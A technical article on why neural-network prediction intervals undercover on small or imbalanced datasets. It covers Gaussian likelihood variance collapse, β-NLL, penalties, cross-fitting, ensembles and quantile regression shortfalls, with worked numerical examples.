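# Overconfident neural network prediction intervals on small, imbalanced datasets, and calibration after training

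## Prediction intervals and how their coverage is measured

A prediction interval is a range, computed from an input, that should contain the true outcome with a stated probability. Neural networks can produce these intervals directly, usually after training with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood or the pinball loss. When the training set is small or has few examples of some kinds of cases, the intervals are often too narrow, and a 90% interval may contain the true value in only 75% or 80% of new cases. Practitioners try to correct this with post-hoc calibration, which adjusts a trained model's uncertainty without retraining its predictions. One widely used form, conformal calibration, sets the interval width from ranked errors on cases that the model was not fitted to.

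Suppose a network predicts the compressive strength of concrete from its recipe and age. For one mix, it predicts 40 megapascals, with a 90% interval from 31.8 to 48.2. A laboratory then crushes a sample and measures 45, which is inside the interval; 50 would have been outside it. Neither result could show whether the 90% label is correct, because the label means that about nine in ten intervals should contain the measured strength over many new mixes.

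### Coverage, overall and by group

The stated probability is the nominal level, written 1 − α, where α is the allowed miss rate (10% for the concrete interval). Coverage is the share of new cases whose true value falls inside the interval. For n test cases with outcomes yᵢ and intervals from L(xᵢ) to U(xᵢ), the estimate is a simple count:

$$\hat C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{L(x_i) \le y_i \le U(x_i)\}$$

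The indicator 𝟙 equals one for a hit and zero for a miss. Coverage below the nominal level is called undercoverage. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) calls an uncertainty estimate overconfident when it undercovers. It also notes that correct coverage does not show that the model is correct. A poor predictor can have correct coverage if its intervals are suitably wide.

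Marginal coverage averages over all inputs. In the guarantees that come with conformal calibration, it also averages over random draws of the calibration set, the labelled data kept out of training and used only to correct the intervals. Group coverage is coverage within one part of the data, such as a rare category or a region of inputs, and it can be far from marginal coverage. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 concrete mixes, 950 ordinary and 50 of an unusual high-strength type. If the intervals cover 92% of the ordinary mixes and 52% of the high-strength ones, marginal coverage is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%. This meets a 90% target exactly, even though the intervals miss the true value for about half of the high-strength mixes.

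The same averaging can hide errors even when no group is rare. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, construct a case in which the noise varies with the input but the model assumes a constant noise level close to the true average. Its 68% intervals contain 65% of the points, but they are too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. The usual check is to bin the test cases by a chosen variable and measure coverage in each bin, which *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) describes as local coverage analysis. *Uncertainty-Aware Solar Flare Regression* (2026) applied this check to conformally calibrated intervals, binning by target value. Coverage fell below 90% in two bins, one for targets of exactly zero and one for targets of 3 and above, because the methods guarantee only marginal coverage.

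### Noise in the outcome and uncertainty about the model

Concrete made from a single recipe varies in strength from batch to batch, and more data about recipes will not remove that variation. This noise in the outcome is called aleatoric uncertainty. The network also estimates the recipe's average strength from a limited sample, and a different sample would have given a different estimate. This uncertainty about the model is called epistemic uncertainty, and in principle more data or a better model can reduce it.

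If θ stands for the network's weights and D for the training data, the variance of a new outcome y at input x splits into the two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x,\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta \mid D}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x,\theta]\big)$$

The first term on the right side is the noise, averaged over the weights that are plausible given the data. The second is the variation in the predicted mean across those weights. Dheur (2025), in *Distribution-Free and Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Probabilistic Machine Learning*, illustrates this variation with two models fitted to the same dataset, which nearly coincide where the data are dense and diverge where data are lacking.

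A prediction interval that accounts for noise but not for error in the network's estimate of the mean covers too few outcomes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 megapascals, the error in the estimated mean has a standard deviation of 3, and both are normally distributed, their combined standard deviation is √(25 + 9) ≈ 5.8. A 90% interval based on the noise alone extends 8.2 megapascals either side of the prediction and covers about 84% of outcomes, averaged over training samples. If a smaller training set raises the standard deviation of the error in the mean to 5, the same interval covers about 76%.

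A prediction interval has to allow for both the noise in the data and the model's error. A confidence interval for the regression function is meant to contain only the true average, so it leaves the noise out, and *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* points out that a prediction interval necessarily encloses the corresponding confidence interval. Counting how many test points fall inside their prediction intervals cannot separate the noise from the model error. Sluijterman and colleagues argue that an overestimate of the noise can compensate for an underestimate of the model error and leave the total about right.

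### What counts as small, and as imbalanced

A dataset is small when it has few cases relative to the flexibility of the model. A few hundred cases can be enough to determine a straight line, while a network could still fit the same points in many different ways. One of the standard regression benchmarks that Sluijterman and colleagues review contains 308 measurements of the air resistance of sailing yachts, with six inputs each. The usual procedure is to train a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on 90% of them, about 277 cases. Including biases, that network has 401 adjustable parameters, which is more than the number of training cases.

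A dataset is imbalanced when it has few cases in some range of the inputs or targets. The concrete data, for example, might contain 1,000 mixes of which only 20 exceed 70 megapascals. So a dataset can be large overall but small in the range of interest. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of aircraft design, where engineers want to know the prediction error for each region of the aircraft, but an expensive dataset often has few samples from particular regions.

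### The Gaussian negative log-likelihood

Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, introduced the approach now common for networks that output their own error bars. They added a second output to an ordinary regression network, so that for each input x it gives a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). An exponential function on the new output keeps the variance positive. Such a mean-variance network treats the outcome as normally distributed around μ(x), and training minimises the negative logarithm of the density at the observed outcome. For one case this Gaussian negative log-likelihood (Gaussian NLL) is

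$$\ell(y;\mu,\sigma^2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

The loss divides the squared error by the variance, so a large σ² reduces the penalty for a given error. The logarithmic term offsets this by increasing with σ². For an error of 10, the loss without its constant is 3.61 at σ = 5, 2.80 at σ = 10 and 3.12 at σ = 20. It is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. Training doesn't require true variances because the squared errors serve as the targets.

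To get a 90% interval, one uses the fact that a normal distribution has 5% of its mass above the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations and 5% below the mean minus the same amount:

$$[\,\mu(x) - 1.645\,\sigma(x),\;\; \mu(x) + 1.645\,\sigma(x)\,]$$

With μ = 40 and σ = 5, the 90% prediction interval μ ± 1.645σ runs from 31.8 to 48.2. The multiplier 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, so it can be wrong if the real errors are skewed or heavy-tailed, even when the mean and variance are correct.

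In Nix and Weigend's original paper, coverage was close to nominal on synthetic data but too low on later points in a recorded series of laser intensities. The synthetic experiment used 1,000 training cases with normal noise, and 94.6% of errors on fresh data lay within two predicted standard deviations, against 95.4% for an exact normal distribution. The laser experiment also had 1,000 points available for fitting. Two standard deviations covered 94.9% of the errors on the training data but 88.0% on 23,950 later points. The laser errors were not normal, so this drop does not isolate the effect of scarce data, but it shows why coverage has to be measured on cases outside the training set.

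### The pinball loss

The other approach makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and estimates its quantiles directly. The quantile at level τ is the value below which a share τ of outcomes should lie. For a predicted quantile q, the pinball loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y-q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.95, an outcome one unit above the prediction gives a loss of 0.95, and an outcome one unit below gives a loss of 0.05. Minimizing the loss therefore raises the prediction until few outcomes lie above it.

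It stops at the right place, as a count of 100 outcomes shows. Suppose 90 of them lie below the current q and 10 above. Raising q by a small step adds 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 times the step to the loss and saves 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 times the step, so it pays to go up. With 98 below and 2 above, the cost is 4.9 and the saving 1.9, so it pays to come down. With 95 below and 5 above, both are 4.75. In general, if F(q) is the probability of an outcome below q, the slope of the expected loss is

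$$(1-\tau)F(q) - \tau\,(1-F(q)) = F(q) - \tau$$

This is negative below the τ-quantile, zero at it and positive above it. Koenker (2017) gives the same derivation in *Quantile regression 40 years on* by differentiating the expected loss, and traces asymmetric linear losses back at least to Francis Edgeworth in 1888.

In *Regression Quantiles*, Koenker and Bassett (1978) turned the idea into a regression method by making the predicted quantile a linear function of the inputs. Neural network quantile regression keeps the loss but replaces the linear function with a network. In the linear case with an intercept, roughly a fraction τ of the training points lie below the fit. More exactly, with p coefficients and n points in general position, the number strictly below lies between τn − p and τn. This guarantee doesn't extend to new points, and it becomes loose when p is large compared with n,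 as with a flexible model on a small dataset.

A 90% interval needs two outputs, trained at τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95. If both quantiles are right, 5% of outcomes fall below the interval, 5% above and 90% inside. For a nominal level of 1 − α, the two outputs are trained at τ = α/2 and τ = 1 − α/2. The interval need not be symmetric around the mean. If weak batches are rarer than unusually strong ones, a quantile network might output 33 and 51 for the concrete mix with a predicted mean of 40.

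### Why coverage needs a width beside it

A model can achieve high coverage with uninformative intervals. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, give the example of a model that always outputs every possible target value and so has perfect coverage. A model could also match a nominal 90% coverage almost exactly by giving an infinite range for a random 90% of inputs and a zero-width range for the rest. Studies therefore usually report the average width, the mean of U(x) − L(x) over the test set, alongside coverage. *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020) uses both measures for 95% intervals on nine regression datasets.

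Interval widths can be compared fairly only between methods that reach the nominal coverage level. Otherwise, a method can produce narrower intervals by leaving out more of the outcomes, as when its intervals are 20% narrower but cover only 82%. The acceptable width depends on the use. In the solar flare work, intervals had to be shorter than two units to stay within adjacent flare classes, and *Uncertainty-Aware Solar Flare Regression* suggests a nominal level of 80% to keep them below that limit. Someone who needs 90% coverage would have to accept wider intervals or find a better predictor.

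### How far to trust a measured coverage

Measured coverage is an estimate from a finite number of test cases. If the true coverage is C and the n test cases are independent, the standard error is √(C(1 − C)/n). At C = 90%, this is 4.2 percentage points with 50 test cases and one point with 900. Each split of the yacht benchmark leaves about 31 cases for testing, which gives a standard error of 5.4 points. Repeating the split 20 times, as the procedure prescribes, makes the average more stable, but all the repeats use the same 308 measurements.

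Adding and subtracting two standard errors is a poor approximation when the proportion is close to one. With 50 hits in 50 the estimated standard error is zero, as if perfect coverage were certain. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues therefore recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which works from exact binomial probabilities. Suppose a network's 90% intervals contain 43 of 50 test outcomes, a measured coverage of 86%. The lower end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is the true coverage p_L at which 43 or more hits would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the upper end is the p_U at which 43 or fewer would be equally improbable:

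$$\sum_{k=43}^{50}\binom{50}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{50-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{43}\binom{50}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{50-k} = 0.025$$

Solving these numerically gives p_L ≈ 73.3% and p_U ≈ 94.2%, so the network's true coverage could be well below the nominal 90% or slightly above it. A network with a true coverage of exactly 90% would get 43 or fewer hits about 23% of the time. If the test set were ten times larger, with 430 hits in 500, the interval would run from about 83% to 89% and exclude the nominal level.

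The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never drops below 95%, but this makes it somewhat wider, and statisticians have proposed shorter alternatives. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares it by simulation with several of them, including the Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals, for samples of 10 to 250 cases. But no formula makes up for missing test cases, and with imbalanced data the shortage is worst in the groups that most need checking. If a test set of 50 contains five cases from a rare group and the prediction intervals cover all five, the measured coverage for that group is 100%, but the Clopper-Pearson interval for that coverage runs from 48% to 100%.

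## Why the Gaussian likelihood gives variances that are too small

A mean-variance network learns its variance from the squared errors on its own training cases. Training the mean on the same cases makes those errors smaller than the errors on new cases, so the predicted variance is too small. The difference is slight with plenty of data, but with little data, or a network flexible enough to pass through every training point, the variance can fall almost to zero.

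### The gradients for the mean and the variance

Write r = y − μ for the residual of one training case. Without its constant, the Gaussian NLL is ½ ln σ² + r²/(2σ²), and its derivatives with respect to the two outputs are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^4} = \frac{\sigma^2 - r^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

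Gradient descent moves each output in the direction opposite to its derivative. The derivative with respect to μ moves μ towards the observed outcome, by less when σ² is large. The derivative with respect to σ² is positive when σ² exceeds the squared residual, negative when σ² is smaller, and zero when they are equal, so training moves the variance towards the squared training residual.

A single squared residual is a very noisy estimate of the variance, but a smooth variance function in effect averages the squared residuals of neighbouring cases. This average is a good estimate if μ(x) is close to the true mean and does not depend on those cases' outcomes, but in a small dataset μ(x) depends on them heavily.

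### A mild case: 50 training cases and 20 inputs

Linear regression shows the size of the effect without any neural network. Suppose there are n = 50 training cases and p = 20 independent, normally distributed inputs, with one coefficient each and no intercept. The noise is normal with the same variance σ² everywhere. Minimising the Gaussian NLL with one shared variance gives the least-squares coefficients and a fitted variance equal to the mean squared residual. On average, the fitted variance and the squared error on a new case are

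$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \frac{n-p}{n}\,\sigma^2 = 0.6\,\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(y_{\text{new}} - \hat\mu(x_{\text{new}}))^2\big] = \Big(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\Big)\sigma^2 \approx 1.69\,\sigma^2$$

The fitted variance is too low because the 20 coefficients fit 20/50 of the noise in the training outcomes, leaving an average residual variance of 0.6σ². Fitting this noise also shifts the coefficients away from their true values, which raises the average error variance on new cases to 1.69σ². A nominal 90% interval extends 1.645 × √0.6 ≈ 1.27σ either side of the prediction, while new errors have a standard deviation of √1.69 ≈ 1.30σ. The interval therefore extends only 0.98 standard deviations each way and covers about 67% of new outcomes. This illustrative calculation uses average variances, and coverage would be higher or lower for individual training sets.

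Errors in the coefficients and the underestimated noise variance reduce coverage by about the same amount. With perfect coefficients but the fitted variance of 0.6σ², coverage would be 80%. With the correct noise variance but the same coefficient errors, it would be 79%. The usual textbook correction, which divides the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n, also gives 79% because it corrects only the variance. More data reduces both problems, and 500 cases with the same 20 inputs give about 89% coverage. With 40 inputs and 50 cases, coverage drops to about 25%.

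Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, proves a general version of the first step. For any fitting method, compare the squared error on a training outcome with the squared error on a fresh outcome drawn at the same input. The second exceeds the first, on average, by

$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(y_i,\, \hat\mu(x_i)\big)$$

This covariance measures how much the prediction at a point moves when the outcome there changes by chance. In the linear example it averages 0.4σ², so the expected squared error rises from 0.6σ² on the training outcomes to 1.4σ² on fresh outcomes at the same inputs. At new inputs, the expected squared error rises to 1.69σ².

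### When the mean passes through the training points

With 50 inputs and 50 cases, the linear model fits every training outcome exactly, and its fitted variance is zero. A network with more parameters than training cases can do the same. The loss then has no lower limit.

For a fixed residual r, the loss is lowest when the variance is r², where it equals ln|r| + ½. This minimum loss is 2.11 for a residual of 5, 0.50 for a residual of 1, −1.80 for 0.1 and −4.11 for 0.01. Every tenfold cut in the residual lowers the minimum loss by 2.3.

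Second, if the residual reaches zero, the loss becomes ln σ. Its derivative with respect to the variance, 1/(2σ²), is always positive, so every training step makes the variance smaller.

Third, the exponential output that keeps the variance positive still allows it to get arbitrarily close to zero. If the network outputs s = ln σ², the derivative of the loss with respect to s is ½(1 − r²/σ²), where r is the residual. This is close to ½ when r is negligible relative to σ, so the gradient on the log-variance does not fade as the variance shrinks.

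Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that one exactly fitted case is enough to make the loss fall without bound, however poor the fit elsewhere. This can happen if the network can lower the variance at that case without much change at neighbouring cases. Their extended paper, *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025), proves that the unpenalised objective has no finite minimum when the mean and variance can be any suitably smooth functions. A better optimiser would not help, since it would only approach zero variance faster.

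In practice, training stops before the variance reaches zero, so the width of the intervals depends on when it stops. Regier tracked this effect in neural posterior estimation, where a network infers the hidden parameters of a simulator from its output. With a Gaussian output, the task is essentially mean-variance regression. In one run with 200 parameters and 10,000 simulated training pairs, the error of the predicted mean on held-out data fell for 337 passes through the training set, while the calibration of the variances got steadily worse. Stopping at the best validation likelihood, the usual rule, meant using the network from pass 278, when the mean could still improve and the variances were already too small.

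In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained the mean until it stopped improving on held-out data, and many of the variances collapsed. For one property in the QM9 molecular dataset, the average test loss was 281. Multiplying every variance by a single constant, chosen on held-out data, reduced it to −1.94. On California house prices, the same correction reduced the loss only from 0.68 to 0.55. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that training on the house prices stopped before the networks came close to fitting every training point.

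### When a large variance slows the mean

The opposite failure comes from the derivative with respect to the mean, (μ − y)/σ². If a network fits one region with errors of about 0.01 and a predicted σ of 0.01, and both are 0.4 in another region, the derivative's magnitude is about 100 in the first region and 2.5 in the second. The well-fitted region therefore has 40 times as much influence on the next update, although the other region needs the correction more. Under squared error, the poorly fitted region would have 40 times as much influence.

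Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that this can halt learning. They trained a network on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise of only 0.01. After ten million updates with the Gaussian NLL, it had not fitted the whole curve and modelled the part it had missed as noise. A network trained with the squared error fitted the curve in 100,000 updates. Intervals in a region the network has failed to fit this way are too wide, which marginal coverage can hide.

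Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies the loss for each case by a power of its own predicted variance:

$$\ell_\beta = \big\lfloor \sigma^{2\beta} \big\rfloor \left( \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} \right), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_\beta}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}$$

Training treats the factor in brackets as a constant. At β = 0 the loss is the Gaussian NLL, and at β = 1 its gradient with respect to the mean is the same as under squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5, where the derivatives in the two regions above both have size 1.

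On standard regression benchmarks, β = 0.5 cut the typical prediction error from 2.25 to 1.12 for energy use in buildings and from 6.08 to 5.61 for concrete strength. The error rose from 1.22 to 2.35 on the 308 yacht measurements, although with a large spread between runs. Likelihoods on test data were mostly similar to or better than those of the standard loss. Seitzer and colleagues also found that methods with a prior distribution on the variance did as well or better on concrete and yacht, probably because the prior limits overfitting when there is little data.

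Newer comparisons support using β-NLL to stabilise training. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) found that restarts and longer training only partly helped a network's variance contract regularly on the Kin8nm benchmark, while β-NLL restored regular contraction there and on two other real datasets. But Jordahn and colleagues saw no sign of stalled learning in networks they trained until the mean converged. They suggest that earlier studies may have stopped training at the best validation likelihood, before the mean was accurate.

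β-NLL does little about overconfidence. The derivative for the variance still vanishes where the variance equals the squared training residual, so the target is as low as before. Regier measured the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance on test data, which should be one and exceeds one when the variances are too small. It was 1.095 with the Gaussian NLL and 1.082 with β-NLL at β = 1. For normal errors, either value would give a nominal 90% interval a coverage between 88% and 89%.

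### Penalties on the mean and the variance

A common way to limit overfitting is to add a penalty on large weights. Wong-Toi and colleagues used separate networks for the mean, with weights θ, and for the inverse of the variance, with weights φ, and gave each its own penalty:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i;\, \mu_\theta(x_i),\, \sigma^2_\phi(x_i)\big) + \lambda_\mu \lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \lambda_\sigma \lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

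They then trained many networks at different combinations of λ_μ and λ_σ, on simulated data and on four standard benchmarks, including concrete and yacht. The same patterns recurred:

| Penalties | Fitted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Both very strong | Flat | Constant |
| Strong on the mean, weak on the variance | Flat | Follows each training residual |
| Weak on the mean | Passes close to every training point | Close to zero |
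| Both moderate, within a narrow range | Follows the main pattern | Follows the noise |

Some of the changes between these patterns were abrupt. When overall regularisation was weak, slightly increasing the penalty on the mean could turn a fit through every point into a flat line, with the variance network fitting all the variation in the data as noise.

The 2025 paper also proves that the objective has no lower bound if only one of the two functions is penalized. If only the variance is penalized, the mean can match every outcome while the variance shrinks toward zero everywhere. A smoothness penalty does not prevent this, because a variance that is equally tiny everywhere is smooth. If only the mean is penalized, a smooth mean can still pass exactly through some data points, and the variance can shrink toward zero at those points. The theory therefore requires both penalties, but it does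 not establish which strengths give correct coverage.

Wong-Toi and colleagues look for good penalty strengths along a single line, on which both penalties increase together from almost no regularisation to very strong regularisation. For a grid of N values, this requires training roughly N networks instead of N². In their comparison on standardised concrete data, the predicted mean had a squared error of 0.11, while β-NLL averaged 15 over six runs that varied enormously. Seitzer and colleagues had no trouble with β-NLL on concrete, so the gap may come more from the training set-up than from the loss.

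The comparison is also weak evidence about coverage. Wong-Toi and colleagues judge the variance by the squared difference between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute residual. For normal noise, the average absolute residual is 0.80σ, so the predicted standard deviation with the best expected score is 20% too small. A nominal 90% interval built from it would cover about 81% of outcomes.

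### Four changes to variance training

In an earlier paper, *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) tried changing how the variance network learns. They first fitted a mean-variance network to 500 noisy points from a curve between x = 0 and x = 10. The network fitted the mean almost perfectly but clearly underestimated the noise. Outside this range, where the predicted mean was wrong, the predicted variance did not increase.

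They proposed four changes:

- Fill each training batch with groups of neighbouring cases, because a case with no neighbours in its batch says almost nothing about the local variance.
- Alternate between updating the mean with the variance fixed and updating the variance with the mean fixed.
- Predict a distribution over possible variances instead of one value. This replaces the normal distribution for the outcome with Student's t-distribution, whose heavier tails allow for an uncertain variance. With five degrees of freedom, for example, a 90% interval extends 2.02 scale units to each side instead of 1.645.
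- Move the variance towards a preset value as an input gets further from the training data.

In tests on four benchmarks, the neighbourhood batches and the t-distribution improved the test likelihood most. Combining all four techniques gave the best result on 10 of 13 datasets. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method whose uncertainty grows naturally away from the data, did better on two small datasets, yacht and Boston house prices.

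The alternating updates cannot remove the shortfall in the linear example. Fitting the coefficients first and the variance afterwards gives the same 0.6σ², because the residuals still come from the outcomes used to fit the coefficients. Detlefsen and colleagues also compared methods by likelihood, which depends on the accuracy of both the mean and the variance, so their ranking does not show which method's intervals had coverage closest to 90%.

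### Restrain the mean, or fit the variance on other data?

The 2025 and 2026 papers disagree about the best response to collapse. Wong-Toi and colleagues want suitable penalties on both the mean and variance outputs, so that the mean never fits the noise. Jordahn and colleagues would leave the mean alone and fit the variance on cases that were not used to train the mean, as Nix and Weigend had already proposed for small networks. Jordahn and colleagues do this by adding simple variance outputs to a trained network.

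Jordahn and colleagues describe two drawbacks of penalties. Tuning them means training a network many times, which often takes too much computation for large models. A penalty might also make predictions worse by stopping a very flexible network from fitting every training point. Such a network's accuracy on new cases can keep improving after it reaches that point, which is called double descent.

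The covariance formula is a reason to estimate the interval width from held-out data. A penalty on the mean reduces the covariance between a training outcome and its prediction, but some remains as long as the outcome influences the fit. The covariance is zero for a case outside the training set. In the linear example, held-out squared errors average 1.69σ² and include the error in the coefficients, so a variance fitted to them has the right size on average.

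However, setting cases aside has serious drawbacks in a small dataset. With 10 of the 50 cases set aside, 40 remain to estimate the coefficients, and the error variance on new cases rises from 1.69σ² to 2.05σ², so correct intervals would be 10% wider. A variance estimated from ten normally distributed residuals also has a standard error of about 45% of its value.

Regier avoids much of this loss of training data with cross-fitting. The method divides the training cases into ten parts and trains ten networks for the mean, each leaving out a different part. It then fits the variance to the residuals on the omitted parts, so every case is used to fit both the mean and the variance.

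One of Regier's experiments isolates the effect of the residuals used to fit the variance. With residuals from the parts omitted from training, the ratio of squared error to predicted variance was 0.99. With residuals from networks that had seen the same cases, the ratio rose to 1.15, although the mean predictions were equally accurate. Ordinary training gave 1.095 even after a search over weight penalties, dropout and network size. Cross-fitting helped most when data were scarce. It raised the test log-likelihood from −240 to −177 with 1,000 training pairs, but only from −125.0 to −123.8 with 100,000.

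That experiment used simulated data with 200 outcomes per case, and the advantage disappeared with two outcomes and 10,000 pairs. The exact sizes may not carry over to an ordinary regression network trained on 200 cases. Neither Regier nor Jordahn and colleagues compared their methods with the two-penalty scheme, so no direct test settles the dispute, but the evidence favours using held-out residuals to set the scale of the variance. Penalties can still be worth using to improve the accuracy of the mean, especially if the dataset is too small to reasonably expect double descent.

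### Errors that are not normal

The multiplier 1.645 is exact only for normal errors. The table gives the coverage of Gaussian intervals with the true mean and standard deviation when the errors are heavy-tailed (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) or strongly skewed (a centred exponential distribution). The last column gives measured results from Jordahn and colleagues for networks with one constant variance. They set the variance on held-out data and averaged the results over 13 prediction tasks.

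| Nominal level | Heavy-tailed errors | Skewed errors | Constant-variance networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.7% | 89.8% | 85.8% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 89.0% |
| 95% | 95.7% | 94.8% | 90.6% |
| 99% | 97.9% | 97.2% | 92.5% |

A heavy-tailed distribution has more errors near zero and more errors very far from it than a normal distribution with the same variance, so Gaussian intervals are too wide at 80% and too narrow at 99%. The measured results have the same pattern. This can happen even if the noise at each input is not heavy-tailed, because a constant variance pools cases with small and large noise, and the pooled errors have heavy tails. Networks that predict a variance for each input came closer to the nominal coverage at 99%, with those trained on the standard Gaussian NLL covering 98.0%.

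Skewness also puts the misses on one side. For the exponential errors, 7.1% of outcomes fall above a nominal 90% interval and none fall below it, instead of 5% on each side. If concrete strengths had the same long tail, but toward weak batches, 7.1% of samples would be weaker than the lower limit, even though total coverage was above 90%.

Coverage can also look adequate when the variance is too small, depending on the shape of the errors. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, a variance 20% below the truth still gives 91.6% coverage at the 90% level, but only 97.2% at the 99% level. A model could therefore pass a check at one nominal level and fail at another. If the mean and variance are correct, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the nominal 90% interval covers at least 63% of outcomes, whatever the distribution. Quantile regression does not assume normal errors, but its intervals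 also tend to cover too few outcomes when data are scarce.

### One network and several

A single mean-variance network predicts one mean for each input. Its training residuals do not show how that mean would have changed with a different training sample, so the predicted variance omits this uncertainty about the model. In the linear example, the missing part is 0.69σ². It can be much larger far from the training data, where the network has no residuals to learn it from.

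Deep ensembles try to supply the missing part by training several networks from different random starting weights. For M networks, the combined mean is the average μ̄(x), and the combined variance is

$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2$$

The second term measures disagreement between the networks. Suppose five networks predict strengths of 37, 39, 40, 41 and 43 megapascals for a concrete mix, each with a standard deviation of 5. The disagreement adds a variance of 4 to the noise variance of 25, so the combined standard deviation is √29 ≈ 5.4. If the combined distribution is treated as normal, the 90% interval extends 8.9 megapascals to each side, compared with 8.2 with the noise variance alone.

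Disagreement between models trained from different starting points is only a substitute for disagreement between models trained on different samples. In the linear example, least squares has a single solution, so every starting point leads to the same coefficients. The second term is therefore zero, and coverage stays at 67% however many models one trains. Neural networks do reach different solutions, but they share the same training data and can make the same mistakes. Detlefsen and colleagues note that the effect of this correlation on the predicted uncertainty is unclear.

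An ensemble can also make intervals too wide. Averaging the networks cancels some of their errors and improves the mean, but the first term still contains variances that the networks learned for their own, less accurate means. Regier found this in every ensemble of the main comparisons. In a task that reconstructs distant galaxies from distorted images, the ratio of squared error to predicted variance was 1.20 for a single network, 0.88 for ten and 0.81 for fifty. On a harder synthetic problem, the ratio fell from 1.51 for one network to 0.29 for ten. The ensembles had better likelihoods than single networks, but their variances were too large instead of too small, and adding more networks moved the ratio further below one.

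## Why quantile regression covers less than it promises

Quantile regression intervals can cover too little even though the method has no variance output that could shrink to zero. Both ends of the interval are estimates, and errors in them lose more coverage than they gain. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) calculated this loss for linear models in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*. It occurs even when the model is correct and training cases far outnumber coefficients.

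### The size of the shortfall

Suppose someone fits a linear model with d inputs and an intercept to n training cases, using the pinball loss at a level τ above ½. The fitted quantile q̂ should lie above a new outcome with probability τ. Bai and colleagues prove that when n and d are large and d/n is small, the actual probability is

$$P\big(y_{\text{new}} \le \hat q(x_{\text{new}})\big) \approx \tau - \left(\tau - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{d}{n}$$

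With τ = 0.9 and ten training cases per input, d/n is 0.1 and the shortfall is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the fitted quantile covers about 86% of outcomes instead of 90%. The formula does not depend on the noise distribution, so noisier data or a heavier tail does not change the shortfall as long as d/n is small.

This is one-sided coverage, the share of outcomes below a single fitted quantile. A 90% prediction interval has two ends, at τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95, and loses coverage at both. With d/n = 0.1, the upper quantile covers 0.95 − 0.45 × 0.1 = 90.5%, so 9.5% of outcomes lie above it instead of 5%. By symmetry, another 9.5% lie below the lower quantile, which leaves 81% inside. Adding the two miss rates in the same way for any nominal level gives

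$$\text{interval coverage} \approx (1-\alpha)\left(1 - \frac{d}{n}\right)$$

Bai and colleagues prove the result for single quantiles and expect a similar one for intervals. The addition is valid if the lower quantile stays below the upper one.

Intervals from the Gaussian NLL lose less coverage in the same setting if the noise is normal. With 500 cases and 20 inputs, they covered about 89% of outcomes in the earlier linear example, while the formula gives 86.4% for quantile regression. The Gaussian fit uses every residual to estimate one variance, whereas each fitted quantile depends mainly on the cases near it.

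### Why errors in opposite directions do not cancel

With limited data, the fitted quantile is too high for some inputs and too low for others. Suppose the strength of concrete is normally distributed around the mean for its mix, with a standard deviation of 5 megapascals. The true 0.9 quantile is then 6.4 megapascals above the mean. Suppose also that the fitted quantile is 2.5 megapascals too high for half of the mixes and 2.5 too low for the other half, so its errors average zero.

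The fitted quantile covers 96.3% of outcomes where it is too high and 78.3% where it is too low, for an average of 87.3%. A quantile that is too low reduces coverage by 11.7 percentage points, while one that is too high adds only 6.3, because outcomes become rarer further into the tail. More outcomes lie between 3.9 and 6.4 megapascals above the mean, the range lost when the quantile is too low, than between 6.4 and 8.9, the range added when it is too high.

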